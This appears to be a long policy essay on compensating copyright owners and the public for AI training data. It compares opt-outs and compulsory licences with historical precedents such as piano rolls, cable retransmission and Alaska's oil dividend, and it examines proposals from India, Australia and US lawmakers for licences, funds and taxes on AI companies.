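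The opinion assumes that publishers who object can negotiate. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, counters that no competition authority has found this to be true. Publishers' dependence on Google for readers supports his argument, since a right to refuse is of little use to a site that can't risk losing those readers.

The judges have only begun deliberating, and they may follow Szpunar and not rule on training. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *First Reflections on AG Szpunar’s Opinion in Like Company* (2026) notes that Hungarian courts have referred two more AI copyright cases to the Court of Justice. Whatever the judges decide, the press publishers' right lasts only about two years after publication, so it will not cover old archives.

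### Post a notice or lose the claim

Opting out is something like staking a mining claim, which a miner had to mark and record to keep strangers off. The penalty for missing a step could be harsh, and the Nevada family that filed a day late lost ten claims. An author who posts a reservation late loses much less. She keeps her copyright and can still object to future copying for training and sue over a chatbot that repeats her work. The notice is also easy to post, especially if one line in a file will soon be enough for four of the largest developers.

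Unlike the miner, who posted notice to acquire a claim, the author must post it to keep part of a right she already has. The Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, forbids countries to make foreign authors' copyright depend on formalities, and some legal scholars think the opt-out reintroduces one. Defenders can reply that the opt-out only limits an exception and leaves the copyright intact.

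Posting notice in the right place is harder for an author than it was for a miner, whose claim was in one place. A photographer's picture may be on a hundred websites, and she can edit robots.txt on only one of them. If a newspaper that licensed the picture leaves its site open, a crawler can collect the picture there without seeing her refusal.

Adverse possession is an even closer parallel, because there too an owner loses out by staying silent. But a landowner who visits can see the trespasser's fence, while a crawler's visit shows up only in the server's logs, which a novelist with a page on someone else's platform never sees. Some owners cannot object at all. A blogger who died in 2015 cannot update her robots.txt, though her copyright lasts until 2085.

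## Compulsory licences from piano rolls to AI training

A compulsory licence could pay authors who never post an opt-out, because the law grants the licence at a set royalty whether or not owners act. It also removes owners' right to refuse, which turns a property rule into a liability rule. Congress has imposed such licences on copyright owners several times. In two cases, an industry had already grown large on unlicensed copying, and the Supreme Court had refused to stop it.

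### Two cents a roll

A player piano plays itself by reading holes punched in a roll of paper. By 1902 Americans owned at least 70,000 of these instruments, and manufacturers were making a million or more rolls a year. A manufacturer bought one copy of the sheet music, punched the tune into a master roll and paid the composer nothing else.

White-Smith, the publisher of "Little Cotton Dolly" and "Kentucky Babe", sued the Apollo Company over piano rolls of both songs. In *White-Smith v. Apollo* (1908) the Supreme Court ruled for Apollo. Justice Day held that a copy of a song had to be a record of it "in intelligible notation", and musicians did not read the rolls. Justice Holmes reluctantly concurred, though he thought anything that mechanically reproduced the music ought to count as a copy. People cannot read a novel in a model's weights either, and in 2025 courts in Munich and London were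 still considering, in part, whether something unreadable can be a copy.

While the case was under way, the Aeolian Company, the largest maker of player pianos, signed contracts with many leading publishers. These gave it exclusive rights to their music if the law ever recognised such rights. Congress wanted composers to be paid without giving Aeolian a monopoly, and so did the smaller manufacturers. Under the Copyright Act of 1909, a composer could refuse to let anyone record a song. Once she had allowed one company to record it, any other company could make its own version by paying a royalty of two cents a copy.

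Dividing the money was easy because each roll or record carried known songs. The manufacturer counted its copies and paid the owner of each song, usually a publisher that shared the money with the songwriter. The new right covered only music published after July 1, 1909, so manufacturers could keep copying all older songs for free. Congress also exempted coin-operated music machines from performance royalties, and jukebox operators didn't have to pay composers for playing their records until 1978.

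Because Congress had written the two-cent royalty into the statute, it stayed the same for 69 years while consumer prices rose about sevenfold. Matching its 1909 value in 1978 would have taken around 14 cents, but Congress raised it to 2.75 cents and left later adjustments to a new Copyright Royalty Tribunal. The rate was 9.1 cents from 2006 to 2022. Record companies and music publishers proposed keeping it there, but the royalty judges who had replaced the tribunal rejected the freeze, partly because the same corporate groups own both record companies and publishers. The rate went up to 12 cents in 2023 and now rises with inflation, but two cents in 1909 would be worth roughly 70 cents today.

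The statutory rate also became a ceiling. A record company would never pay a publisher more than the rate at which it could use the song anyway, and many singers who wrote their own songs signed contracts accepting three-quarters of that rate. Listeners benefited because anyone could record a new version of a hit, and record companies benefited too. Songwriters got far more than they had under *White-Smith*, which left them nothing, but they got less each year.

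### Cable television

Clarksburg and Fairmont, in the hills of West Virginia, had poor television reception, so a company called Fortnightly put up tall antennas, picked up stations 50 to 80 miles away and sent their programmes by cable to homes that paid a monthly fee. It had no licence from the programmes' owners. United Artists, which had licensed its films to some of those stations, sued and lost in *Fortnightly v. United Artists* (1968). The Supreme Court reasoned that a cable system did what a viewer's own antenna did, and that a viewer does not perform a film by watching it. In *Teleprompter v. CBS* (1974) the Court extended this reasoning to stations imported from hundreds of miles away. By then cable reached millions of homes.

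Congress settled the matter in the Copyright Act of 1976, which let cable systems retransmit any station the FCC allowed them to carry. In return, the systems paid a percentage of their basic subscription receipts into a common fund every six months. The percentage depended on the number of distant stations they carried. Local stations cost nothing extra, and nobody paid for the years before 1978. A large system with $1 million in half-yearly receipts and two distant independent stations owed 0.675% for the first and 0.425% for the second, or $11,000.

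A royalty set as a percentage of receipts holds its value better than one set in cents, because it rises when the cable company raises its prices. But the price can still be badly wrong. After the FCC lifted its limits on distant stations, the tribunal charged cable systems 3.75% of receipts for each station they had not previously been allowed to carry. A system with $1 million in receipts owed $37,500 per station, and many systems dropped stations to avoid the charge.

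The division was much harder than for records, because the money came as a single sum. The tribunal had to decide how much of it was due for films, baseball or the evening news. For 1978, the first year, it gave 75% to film studios and producers of syndicated programmes, 12% to sports leagues, 5.25% to public television, 4.5% to music and 3.25% to commercial broadcasters. The parties appealed, and they have disputed the division for later years too. In more recent proceedings, much of the evidence came from surveys that asked cable executives how they would split a fixed programme budget between categories. In 2018 the royalty judges issued their division of the money for 2010 to 2013.

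Cable television provides some evidence of what the owners gave up. In 1992 Congress adopted a property rule that let broadcasters demand payment before cable systems could carry their signals. By around 2020 analysts estimated that stations collected more than $10 billion a year this way, while the compulsory licence had been bringing in about $200 million a year. The comparison exaggerates the loss, because the $10 billion is mostly for local stations with football and other popular programmes, while the licence mainly charges for distant stations. Still, I would not expect a fifty-fold difference if the statutory price were close to what owners could have bargained for.

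### Levies on copying machines

European countries had to deal with copying that nobody could monitor. In the 1950s and 1960s, Germans began taping music at home. GEMA, the songwriters' society, wanted shops to record the identity of everyone who bought a tape recorder. Germany's Federal Court of Justice refused in 1964 because enforcement would have meant looking into people's homes. In 1965, parliament allowed copying for private use and made the manufacturers and importers of recorders pay for it.

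Many European countries now add a levy to devices and storage, regardless of what the buyer copies. In Germany it is about €6 on a mobile phone. Collecting societies divide the money using surveys, sales and broadcast figures, and some of it never reaches individual authors. French law, for example, sends a quarter to cultural projects. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2010 that countries may not charge the levy indiscriminately on equipment sold to businesses, which are unlikely to make private copies. In 2013 it accepted that a country could spend half the money on social and cultural institutions.

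The levies show that a country can pay authors without tracing each use, but they are less effective at reaching authors who belong to no society. Germany's writers' society, VG Wort, has partly solved this for the web. A writer puts an invisible counter on her page and receives a small payment if the text is long enough and gets at least 1,500 visits a year. A similar scheme would suit bloggers whose work ended up in training data, though visits may have little to do with how useful a page is to a developer.

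### India's mandatory licence

The most complete plan for AI training came from India in December 2025, when a committee set up by the Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade published a working paper called *One Nation, One License, One Payment*. Under the plan, developers could train on any copyrighted work they had lawfully accessed, and owners could not withhold their work. Ikigai Law's *Exploring The DPIIT's Working Paper On Generative AI And Copyright* (2025) sets out the steps.

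A developer would file a form summarising the datasets it had used. Once it sold an AI system, it would pay a percentage of that system's global gross revenue each year. A government-appointed committee of officials, lawyers, technical experts and representatives of both industries would set the percentage and revise it every three years, and courts could review its decisions. The money would go to a single non-profit body, the Copyright Royalties Collective for AI Training, which would divide each payment between classes of work, such as books or music, according to how much of each the developer reported using. A collecting society for each class would then pay the owners who had registered their works, whether or not they were members.

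If a class of works has no society, the collective would hold that class's money for up to three years and then put it into a welfare fund. In a lawsuit over unpaid royalties, the developer would have to prove that it had not trained on the disputed work. That rule is sensible because only the developer knows what it trained on.

The committee also wanted developers to pay for systems they had already trained. This goes further than anything Congress did for composers or film studios and would reach the companies that copied before 2023. The amount recovered would depend on a percentage that nobody has set.

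The committee rejected voluntary licensing because there were so many owners. It rejected an opt-out because small creators would struggle to use it and developers would have gaps in their data. According to BananaIP's *Use of copyright works for AI in India*, India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology supported the plan, but Nasscom, the technology industry's association, dissented. Nasscom wanted an exception with a machine-readable opt-out, much like Europe's. The Takshashila Institution's *Working Paper on Generative AI and Copyright (Part 1)* (2026), a submission from an Indian think tank, also proposed this, along with commercial licences for private datasets.

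The plan has since stalled. The department extended the consultation to February 6, 2026 (Storyboard18's *DPIIT extends consultation on generative AI–copyright framework till February 6* (2026)). The committee had promised a second paper, on the ownership of AI output, for about the same time, but had still not published it in October, according to the Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026).

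In the meantime, the news agency ANI had sued OpenAI for training on its articles and asked for an interim injunction. Justice Amit Bansal of the Delhi High Court refused it on July 24, 2026, as Thyagarajan reports in *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*. He found provisionally that the training was fair dealing, India's narrower counterpart of fair use, so OpenAI would not have to pay for it. He also thought that building a language model would be "economically unviable" if developers had to take licences from many sources, whereas the committee's plan would require only one.

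The ruling is provisional and concerns ANI's facts, but it weakens the committee's position. A developer that already has the data for free has no reason to want a licence it must pay for, just as hardrock miners lose nothing when a royalty bill fails. The piano-roll makers also won in court, and Congress made them pay royalties a year later. But their industry was divided, because Aeolian's rivals feared losing access to the music. No Indian developer seems to face a similar threat yet.

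### Brazil, Europe and Australia

Brazil's Senate passed an AI bill in December 2024 that would keep copyright owners' right to refuse the use of their works and require companies that train commercial systems on those works to pay them. Developers would have to disclose the protected works they used. The amount owed would depend partly on the developer's size and the effect on competition. Foreign owners would qualify for payment only if their own countries treated Brazilians the same way. The bill then went to the Chamber of Deputies, where a special committee took it up in 2025.

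In a non-binding resolution of March 2026, the European Parliament called for fair payment when developers train on protected works and asked the European Commission to consider payment for past use. It rejected a general licence for a flat fee, which is roughly what India's committee proposed. The Dutch legal scholar Martin Senftleben has suggested charging for AI output rather than training. The money would go through collecting societies to support human authors, and the scheme would work much like the levy on tape recorders.

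Germany has no comparable levy on training. Its culture minister, Wolfram Weimer, suggested a 10% charge on large online platforms such as Google and Meta in May 2025, but the aim was to support the media. The US Copyright Office considered a compulsory licence in its May 2025 report and advised the government to let the voluntary licensing market develop first.

Spain proposed a milder scheme than India's in 2024 but abandoned it. The draft decree would have let collecting societies license works to AI developers on behalf of non-member authors, unless those authors opted out. SpicyIP's *One Nation, Forced Licenses, Multiple Payments* (2026), a critique on an Indian law blog, cites an informal survey of the reaction, which found that authors were not much interested in the money and would have preferred that nobody license their work for AI at all.

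Australia seems closest to a decision. Its government ruled out a free exception for text and data mining in October 2025. The following summer, AI companies offered to pay into a fund for creatives every year and spend tens of billions on data centres in exchange for an exception (TheLawyerMag's *AI companies’ pitch of creatives-focused fund faces pushback in copyright law impasse*). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said in July 2026 that training on Australian work without the artist's control was theft. But his government was consulting on statutory, collective and voluntary licensing, with draft legislation to follow, according to Hamilton Locke's *No free pass for AI*.

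In September the press published leaked proposals to allow training on local content (Information Age's *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (2026)). One reported option would protect developers from lawsuits if they paid into a pool or signed a set number of deals with rights holders. In an October open letter, the News/Media Alliance (2026), which represents American publishers, and other groups said this would let companies take content without permission and destroy the market for voluntary licences. Requiring a set number of deals seems the worst version to me, because a developer could meet it by paying only the cheapest or most troublesome publishers.

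### Setting the price

Congress set the royalty for piano rolls at two cents, and it could set a percentage for AI training in the same way. Under most modern schemes, a tribunal instead estimates what a willing buyer would have paid a willing seller. It looks for similar deals, but the law has usually already influenced them.

Suppose a developer values permission to train on a book at $100 and thinks there is a 60% chance that a court will call the training fair use. It will pay at most $40 for a licence. If a tribunal takes $40 as the market price, the owner bears the full discount for a legal risk that the new law has removed. The Anthropic settlement would be too high a benchmark, since its roughly $3,100 a book was a penalty for piracy.

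Negotiations under a compulsory licence have the same problem. Australia's schools and universities have long copied under statutory licences, and most of this copying now takes place under commercial agreements. Both sides know that the Copyright Tribunal will decide if they fail to agree. Copyright Agency, the society that collects much of the money, describes the talks as happening in the licence's "shadow" in its *Response to CAIRG ‘Copyright and AI Consultation Paper’* (2025). This keeps costs down, but it also means that later deals cannot show whether the tribunal's price was right.

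The base of a royalty matters as much as its rate. India's committee chose gross revenue because it is easy to find in a company's accounts, but a developer that is losing money then owes as much as a profitable one with the same revenue. A company that gives its model away and profits from it indirectly, through advertising for instance, might pay very little. Charging on global revenue is worse, because if twenty countries each took 1%, a developer would pay 20% of its revenue for training on largely the same data. Countries could avoid this by charging only on sales to their own residents, though India would then collect less.

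The critics' main complaint is that officials would set the price too low. The Digital Creators Coalition (2026), a group of American rights holders' organisations, told Albanese that creators would receive a tiny fraction of what their work was worth, and that developers would stop signing voluntary licences. The second claim fits the history of the record business, where hardly anyone paid more than the statutory rate. A law could protect the deals publishers now make by exempting existing contracts and future articles from the licence. Whether owners would be underpaid depends on what they would otherwise get, which may be tens of millions of dollars for a news group with lawyers but is nothing for most people who have written on the web.

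To gauge what training data might really cost, Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, calculated the cost of paying people to write from scratch the training text for 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. Using wage rates that they consider very conservative, they estimated it at 10 to 1,000 times the cost of training the model.

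Paying people to write 10 trillion tokens of training text, or about 7.5 trillion words, would cost $37.5 billion if they wrote 1,000 words an hour and earned $5 an hour. That is 75 times the cost of a $500 million training run. Doubling the wage or halving the writing speed would double the cost of the text.

Kandpal and Raffel's estimate measures the labour that went into the text, and I do not think a tribunal can derive a royalty from it. Nobody would pay people to write a billion forum posts from scratch, and most of the writers had other reasons to write, or had already been paid by readers and employers. The texts also remain available to everyone after training. The estimate does make it hard to claim that a 1% royalty would fully pay for the work.

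### Dividing the money

If a developer earned $10 billion a year from its models, a 1% royalty would raise $100 million. Divided equally among 500,000 works, that is $200 each, and an owner would need more than fifteen years of payments to match what Anthropic paid per book for piracy. Divided among 50 million works, it is $2 each, and the cost of checking who owns a work and sending the money could use up most of it.

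India's plan would pay only the owners of registered works, so whether they got $200 or $2 per work would depend little on how many works the developer copied. If a developer trained on 50 million works in some class and owners had registered 500,000 of them, those owners would get $200 per work, partly for other people's writing. They would also have a reason not to tell other owners about the register, since more registrations would reduce their payments.

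Large catalogues would register first, as large publishers did with the US Copyright Office. The collecting societies could also pay according to market value, and the working paper mentions market share and viewing figures as possible measures. SpicyIP objects that this favours the best organised media industries, and that creators in trades without a society may get nothing. American music has already run into the same problem. In 2021 streaming services handed the collecting body $424 million in song royalties they had not matched to an owner, and the law lets it eventually distribute unclaimed money by market share.

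A fund could instead pay people without matching them to a dataset. The Strategist's *Compensating creators while unlocking AI training in Australia* proposes that developers buy a permit to train, while a separate fund pays creators along the lines of Australia's Public Lending Right, which pays authors because libraries lend their books. In the British version, each loan earns an author a few pence, and no author can receive more than £6,600 a year, which stops bestselling novelists from taking most of the money. A cap could be applied to AI royalties just as easily. Payments would reflect each writer's contribution less accurately, since a writer whose work taught a model a great deal might receive less than one whose novels are popular in libraries.

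The other dispute is over how long the payments last. Spain's draft capped them at three years. India's plan has no end date, and SpicyIP complains that a developer could pay for ever for one round of training. It adds that some research shows models discarding what they memorised and keeping only general patterns. That research studied small networks learning simple tasks, and a royalty for using a text does not depend on whether the model remembers it. There is a better case for a time limit, though it would help today's developers if it ran from when they first trained a model.

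### The right to refuse

Some owners want to keep their work out of AI models whatever the price. A novelist may not want to help build a machine that writes novels, and a newspaper may want to license one developer and turn away another. Under the 1909 licence, a composer could still refuse to have a song recorded, and lost that control only after permitting a first recording. India's committee proposes no similar right of refusal for an author who has published a book. Its licence covers only works that a developer has lawfully accessed, so a paywall should still give some protection. SpicyIP points out that it is less clear whether a site could keep using robots.txt, or whether doing so would interfere with the developers' new right.

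The committee replies that refusals would make models worse and let large owners hold out for higher prices. The evidence that models would be worse is fairly thin, since plenty of good text seems to remain available despite blocking. The argument about holding out is stronger, but it applies to collecting societies and big publishers, and hardly to a single poet. A law could let individual authors refuse while still requiring the owners of large catalogues to license. The case for a compulsory price is strongest for copying that has already happened, because neither group has much left to refuse.

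India's plan would also charge developers for using work published under a Creative Commons licence that permits commercial use, even though the author has already given them permission to use the work for free. She could choose not to register, but her share would then go to those who did.

### Treaties and developers abroad

The Berne Convention expressly allows the older compulsory licences. A country may set terms for recording songs whose composers have already permitted a recording, and for retransmitting broadcasts, as long as the owners receive fair payment. The convention has no such clause for AI training, so a compulsory licence for training would have to satisfy the general test for exceptions to copyright. That test permits exceptions only in special cases that do not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work or unreasonably harm the author's legitimate interests.

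Payment makes the last condition easier to meet. The delegates who drafted the test in 1967 thought it might allow photocopying inside companies if the companies paid. The other conditions are harder to meet. A licence covering every published work is not obviously a special case, and the more training deals publishers sign, the more training looks like a normal way to exploit a text. A country would therefore have found such a licence easier to defend in 2020 than it would now.

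Paying only one's own citizens may also conflict with copyright treaties, which generally require countries to treat foreign authors as well as local ones. The Digital Creators Coalition argues that a fund for Australians would break this promise in Australia's trade agreement with the United States. India's registration rule may be open to a similar challenge under the Berne Convention's ban on formalities. Defenders would find it difficult to argue that the payment is a new benefit outside copyright when the same law takes away the author's right to refuse.

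Developers can also avoid paying for a licence that charges for copying within a country's borders by training elsewhere, the problem Getty ran into in London. The European levies suggest a way round this, because an importer pays on every phone sold in Germany, wherever it was made. A royalty on revenue from local customers would work the same way. India's plan is tied to sales of AI systems, and the permit proposed in *The Strategist* relies on companies wanting to sell in Australia.

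A company would have to leave the market to avoid such a charge, which it might do in a small country but probably not in India. But its home government could complain on its behalf. According to the Digital Creators Coalition, the US government and both the creative and technology industries opposed India's plan.

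## Paying the public through resource funds, data rent and shared training data

India's plan would pay only copyright owners who register their works. Much training data comes from people who will never register anything, such as forum users, people whose chats a developer trained on, and communities whose stories are too old for copyright.

An individual writer's claim may be worth almost nothing, even if it is valid. If a developer trained on 10 trillion tokens of text and divided its entire $10 billion of annual revenue among the writers by length, a hundred-word forum post would earn 13 cents. A single post or novel matters to the model only as part of the whole collection.

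Bearer-Friend and Polcz, two tax and property scholars, argue in *Sharing the Algorithm* that everyone has an equal claim, because developers harvested people's conversations, faces and voices as well as books. Equal payment would give a newspaper columnist the same amount as someone who has never been online. Alaska has paid its residents equally since 1982 for oil that few of them helped find.

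### Alaska's oil dividend

Congress let the new state of Alaska choose about 103 million acres of federal land, on condition that it keep the minerals under any land it sold and lease them. The state's choices included Prudhoe Bay, where oil companies discovered a huge oil field in 1968. Alaska Natives had never ceded their land. In 1971 Congress extinguished their claims in return for 44 million acres and $962.5 million, and this settlement helped clear the way for a pipeline.

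A single oil lease sale in 1969 brought Alaska $900 million. The legislature spent it within a few years, and many voters thought it had wasted the money. In 1976 they approved a constitutional amendment that puts at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties and lease payments into the Alaska Permanent Fund. The legislature may invest the fund's principal but not spend it. On $100 of oil at a 12.5% royalty, the state receives $12.50 and must save at least $3.13.

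Alaska's first dividend law, in 1980, rewarded people for arriving early. It offered each adult $50 for every year of residence since statehood in 1959, so a one-year resident would have received $50 and someone who had lived there since statehood $1,050. Ronald and Patricia Zobel, who had moved there in 1978, sued. The US Supreme Court struck the law down in 1982, and the state instead paid $1,000 to everyone who had lived there for at least six months.

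The dividend has since ranged from $331 in 1984 to $3,284 in 2022. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a weighted mix of similar states and found no effect on total employment, though part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. Matthew Berman, an economist in Anchorage, estimated that the payments cut poverty among rural Alaska Natives by about a fifth. Another study found that drug and alcohol incidents rose and property crimes fell in the weeks after payment. The payments were only one or two thousand dollars a year, so these results provide little evidence about the effects of an income that people could live on.

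The amendment protects the fund but not the dividend, which a state law sets at roughly half the fund's average yearly income. When oil prices fell in 2016, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the dividend money, which cut the payment from around $2,050 to $1,022. Alaska's Supreme Court upheld the veto because the legislature has to approve dividend spending each year, like any other spending.

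Alaska's dividends now compete with schools and roads for state money. Mike Dunleavy won the governorship in 2018 after promising bigger payments. The next year he vetoed $130 million of the state university's funding, though he later settled for a smaller cut. The 2025 dividend was $1,000, which buys less than a third of what $1,000 bought in 1982.

An article in Bloomberg Law proposes copying Alaska by taxing businesses on their revenue from AI models and putting the money into a national fund. The main difference is that Alaska owned the oil and collected royalties as a landlord, whereas no government owns the text on the web, so a government would have to justify the payment as a tax. *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron 2026) adds that technology companies are very unlike the industries that usually pay for such funds. A state also has good reason to save part of its oil income because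 oil runs out, whereas text does not.

### Ground rent for data

Thomas Paine's case for paying everyone does not depend on state ownership. In *Agrarian Justice* (1797), he argued that land had originally belonged to all humanity, so a farmer who cultivates a field owns the crops and the improvements but owes everyone else a ground rent for the land. Paine proposed a 10% charge on property at inheritance to fund a grant of £15 to each person at 21 and £10 a year from the age of 50. He wanted to keep private land while making sure that it left nobody worse off than before.

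*AI automation is enclosure* (Vipra, 2025), published in a Cambridge law journal, applies this to AI and compares AI developers with the landlords who fenced England's common fields. Vipra argues that developers are enclosing people's ability to earn a living from their minds. In this comparison, data corresponds to the land and the developers' talent to its cultivation. Vipra would charge developers for each gigabyte they train on and pay the money out as a basic income, which people would receive as a right and not as charity.

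The comparison with enclosure depends on AI taking people's jobs, since people can still read a page after a crawler has copied it. Vipra assumes the companies' predictions of mass automation are correct to see what policy would follow. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) found no evidence of widespread job losses from AI as of July 2026. If such losses never come, the case for a data rent is much weaker.

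A charge per gigabyte is easy to calculate but doesn't reflect how much the data contributes to a model. Ten trillion tokens of text take up about 40,000 gigabytes, while a million hours of compressed video, at one gigabyte an hour, take up a million. A developer that used both would pay 25 times as much for the video, even if the text contributed more. Developers could also pay less by training on text their own models had written, unless the charge covered that too.

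Vipra accepts that any rate would be somewhat arbitrary, as Paine's was. An assessor can estimate the ground rent of a farm from the price of an empty field nearby. The closest equivalent for training data is Common Crawl, which is free.

Measuring what data contributes doesn't settle its price either. Suppose a model earns $100 but would earn nothing if it lacked either its data or its computing power. Each then seems responsible for the whole $100. In 2024, Norway's National Library trained language models with and without copyrighted material. Newspapers and books improved the results overall, though fiction may have made them worse. The experiment shows which texts help at a given level of computing power, but not how to divide the income between the texts and the computers.

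One could instead estimate the rent by subtracting from revenue the costs that have market prices. If a model brings in $10 billion, computing and staff cost $8 billion and investors need a $1 billion return, the rent is $1 billion. But if ten equally good developers had trained on the same pages, competition would push prices down until that rent disappeared, and customers would get the benefit of the data. So a lasting rent probably comes more from scarce chips or a lead over rivals than from text that all of them have, although early copying may have helped to create the lead.

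### A share of the companies

Taking shares in AI companies avoids having to value the data, because a shareholder owns part of everything, including the chips and the engineers' work. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed this in the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which he introduced in the U.S. Senate on June 18, 2026. The largest AI companies would pay a one-time 50% tax in stock. Fortune (2026) puts the threshold at $200 million in annual sales. A company with other lines of business would have to separate its AI business first. Seven commissioners would run the fund and use its shareholder votes to block decisions they thought harmful.

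The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* argues that the public should share in the proceeds of AI because it rests on "the collective knowledge of humanity". It does not derive the 50% stake from that argument. A 5% dividend on $7 trillion would be $350 billion a year, or a little over $1,000 for each American, and the companies would have to pay the same amount to their other shareholders. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not profitable, so for now a fund that relied on them would have to sell shares to pay the public.

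The bill is not law, and its opponents would challenge it in court. Bearer-Friend and Polcz, who also propose a one-time tax paid in shares, expect companies to call it a taking of property, which would require the government to pay full value. Supporters writing for the LPE Project point to a 1929 case in which the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells, which the state used to restock the Chesapeake Bay. That case supports collecting a tax in something other than money, but it hardly settles whether Congress can take half of a company.

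There is already one small example of people receiving shares because a company scraped their data. Clearview AI collected photographs of faces from the web, and in 2025 a federal judge approved a class-action settlement that promised the class a 23% stake in the company.

President Trump has discussed voluntary stakes with AI companies. He said that the public "essentially becomes a partner with the companies" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The Financial Times reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that each leading developer give the government a 5% stake (Moon, 2026). The White House had published no details by July, according to the Congressional Research Service.

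OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund in April 2026. The fund would invest in AI companies and in other businesses that use AI, and could pay its returns directly to citizens. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the company's ideas "early and exploratory", and the proposal does not specify who would fund it. Gardels, in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, notes that Altman has separately suggested an annual levy of 2.5% of large companies' market value, paid in shares. The public would then own about 22% of these companies after ten years and about half after 27.

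Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* ties its proposals to unemployment. If unemployment is around 5%, it suggests letting people hold stakes in AI companies in existing capital accounts. It reserves sovereign wealth funds, equity sharing and basic income for "unprecedented" unemployment. This differs greatly from a data rent, because Anthropic would owe the public nothing extra for having used the public's writing unless many people lost their jobs.

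The companies may also gain from having the government as a shareholder. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that they want insurance against regulation. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) puts a 2% stake in a $3 trillion company at $60 billion, which would give the government a reason to help the company grow. The American Action Forum, a conservative policy institute, thinks a government shareholder would protect incumbents from competition. Sanders's commissioners would also be tempted to favor the companies whenever a safety rule threatened to shrink the dividend.

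A tax paid in shares also becomes less fair the longer Congress waits. If Congress imposed it before a company sold shares to the public, founders and early investors would bear most of it. After that sale, it would also fall on people who had bought at full price, as in Tullock's trap. Hornstein reports in *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds* that some of the largest public pension plans stand to gain from AI investments well before any national fund exists. A later tax would transfer part of those gains from retired teachers to the public as a whole.

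### Taxing revenue, tokens or profits

Representatives Greg Casar, Sara Jacobs and Valerie Foushee introduced a House bill in the summer of 2026 that would tax large AI companies in cash. A company would pay 2% of the value of its tokens or 3% of its AI revenue, whichever was greater, and the rates would rise with unemployment (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). The 3% rate would have raised about $510 million from Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The tax would pay for jobs in areas such as housing and child care.

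Tom Steyer proposed a token tax for California while running for governor, with the revenue going to a sovereign wealth fund. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has also proposed a token tax, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive*. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026) reports that he would tax AI companies or capital gains to pay for a basic income if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour.

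None of these taxes is designed to measure the contribution of data. A token tax charges the same rate for a poem as for a spreadsheet formula. The Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here* warns that the cost of a token tax would spread to everyone who buys goods made with AI. A revenue tax, like a mining royalty on gross sales, can turn a thin profit into a loss.

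Vincent (2026), who has researched data dividends for years, tries to tie a tax on AI rent to the training data. Under his "presumptive commons-rent tax", the government would assume that a set share of a capable model's rent came from the data commons, with 50% as a placeholder. If a model earned $10 billion in rent, $5 billion would be taxable. A developer could reduce that to $2.5 billion by showing that it had properly acquired half of the data behind the model's abilities.

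Like India's plan, this puts the burden of proof on the developer. But a developer could escape the tax by licensing from publishers, and the money would then go to people who already had something to sell. Forum users and unregistered authors would lose their share unless they had joined a group that could sell their data. Auditors would also have to trace a model's abilities to particular data, which researchers can do only roughly.

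Many economists would tax profits instead, regardless of their source. The Tax Foundation's *Should We Tax Artificial Intelligence?* favors reforms that make sense however AI develops. A profits tax doesn't depend on a theory of data, and it applies equally to chipmakers, cloud companies and chatbot developers. A company that spent $50 billion to earn $50 billion would owe nothing because it made no profit.

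The corporate income tax can take a long time to collect. American law lets a company use past losses to offset up to 80% of its income in a later year. A developer with large enough past losses that then earned $5 billion would pay the 21% tax on only $1 billion, or $210 million. Its founders could meanwhile have sold their shares at prices based on decades of expected profits.

Capital gains tax applies to some of those sales. But a founder who never sells can borrow against the shares, and under current law the heirs owe no income tax on the gain that built up before the founder's death. Closing that gap would tax the early winners without any estimate of what data is worth, so it seems to me a better way to raise money than a special tax on data. It would not give the public votes in the companies, and, like Sanders's fund, it would pay nothing to a blogger in Lagos whose pages are in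 the same training sets.

### Sharing the data itself

Governments and non-profits can also share the training data itself instead of the income from it. In June 2025, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and its partners released the Common Pile, about eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text. Two small models they trained on it performed about as well as Meta's early Llama models of the same size. Harvard's library released nearly a million public-domain books the same month. In Britain, an official adviser's 2025 plan recommended building a collection of copyright-cleared material from bodies such as the British Library and the BBC, which the country could license abroad.

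Opening a public collection of training data doesn't require deciding how much of a model's value comes from data, but the benefit goes to whoever can afford the computers. Common Crawl is already a shared collection, and companies have trained on it without owing the public anything. A public collection helps universities and small companies most when it gives them material equivalent to what large developers already have. Altman's "universal basic compute" addresses the need for computers. Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* (2026) describes it as giving people access to AI's productive power instead of cash.

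Regulators can also force a company to share its data. The EU's Digital Markets Act requires Google to offer rival search engines anonymised data about searches and clicks on fair terms. DuckDuckGo, a rival, complained that Google's anonymisation method left out about 99% of search queries. In September 2025 an American judge, Amit Mehta, ordered Google to share parts of its search index and some user data with qualified competitors, after finding that it had illegally kept its monopoly. Google appealed.

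### The AT&T patents

The best evidence on forced sharing comes from patents. In 1949 the US government sued AT&T, which ran most of the country's telephones and bought its equipment from its own subsidiary, Western Electric. Under the consent decree that settled the case in 1956, AT&T kept Western Electric but had to stay out of most other businesses. It also had to license all its existing patents royalty-free, including those on the transistor, which its Bell Laboratories had invented. It had to license later patents at reasonable royalties.

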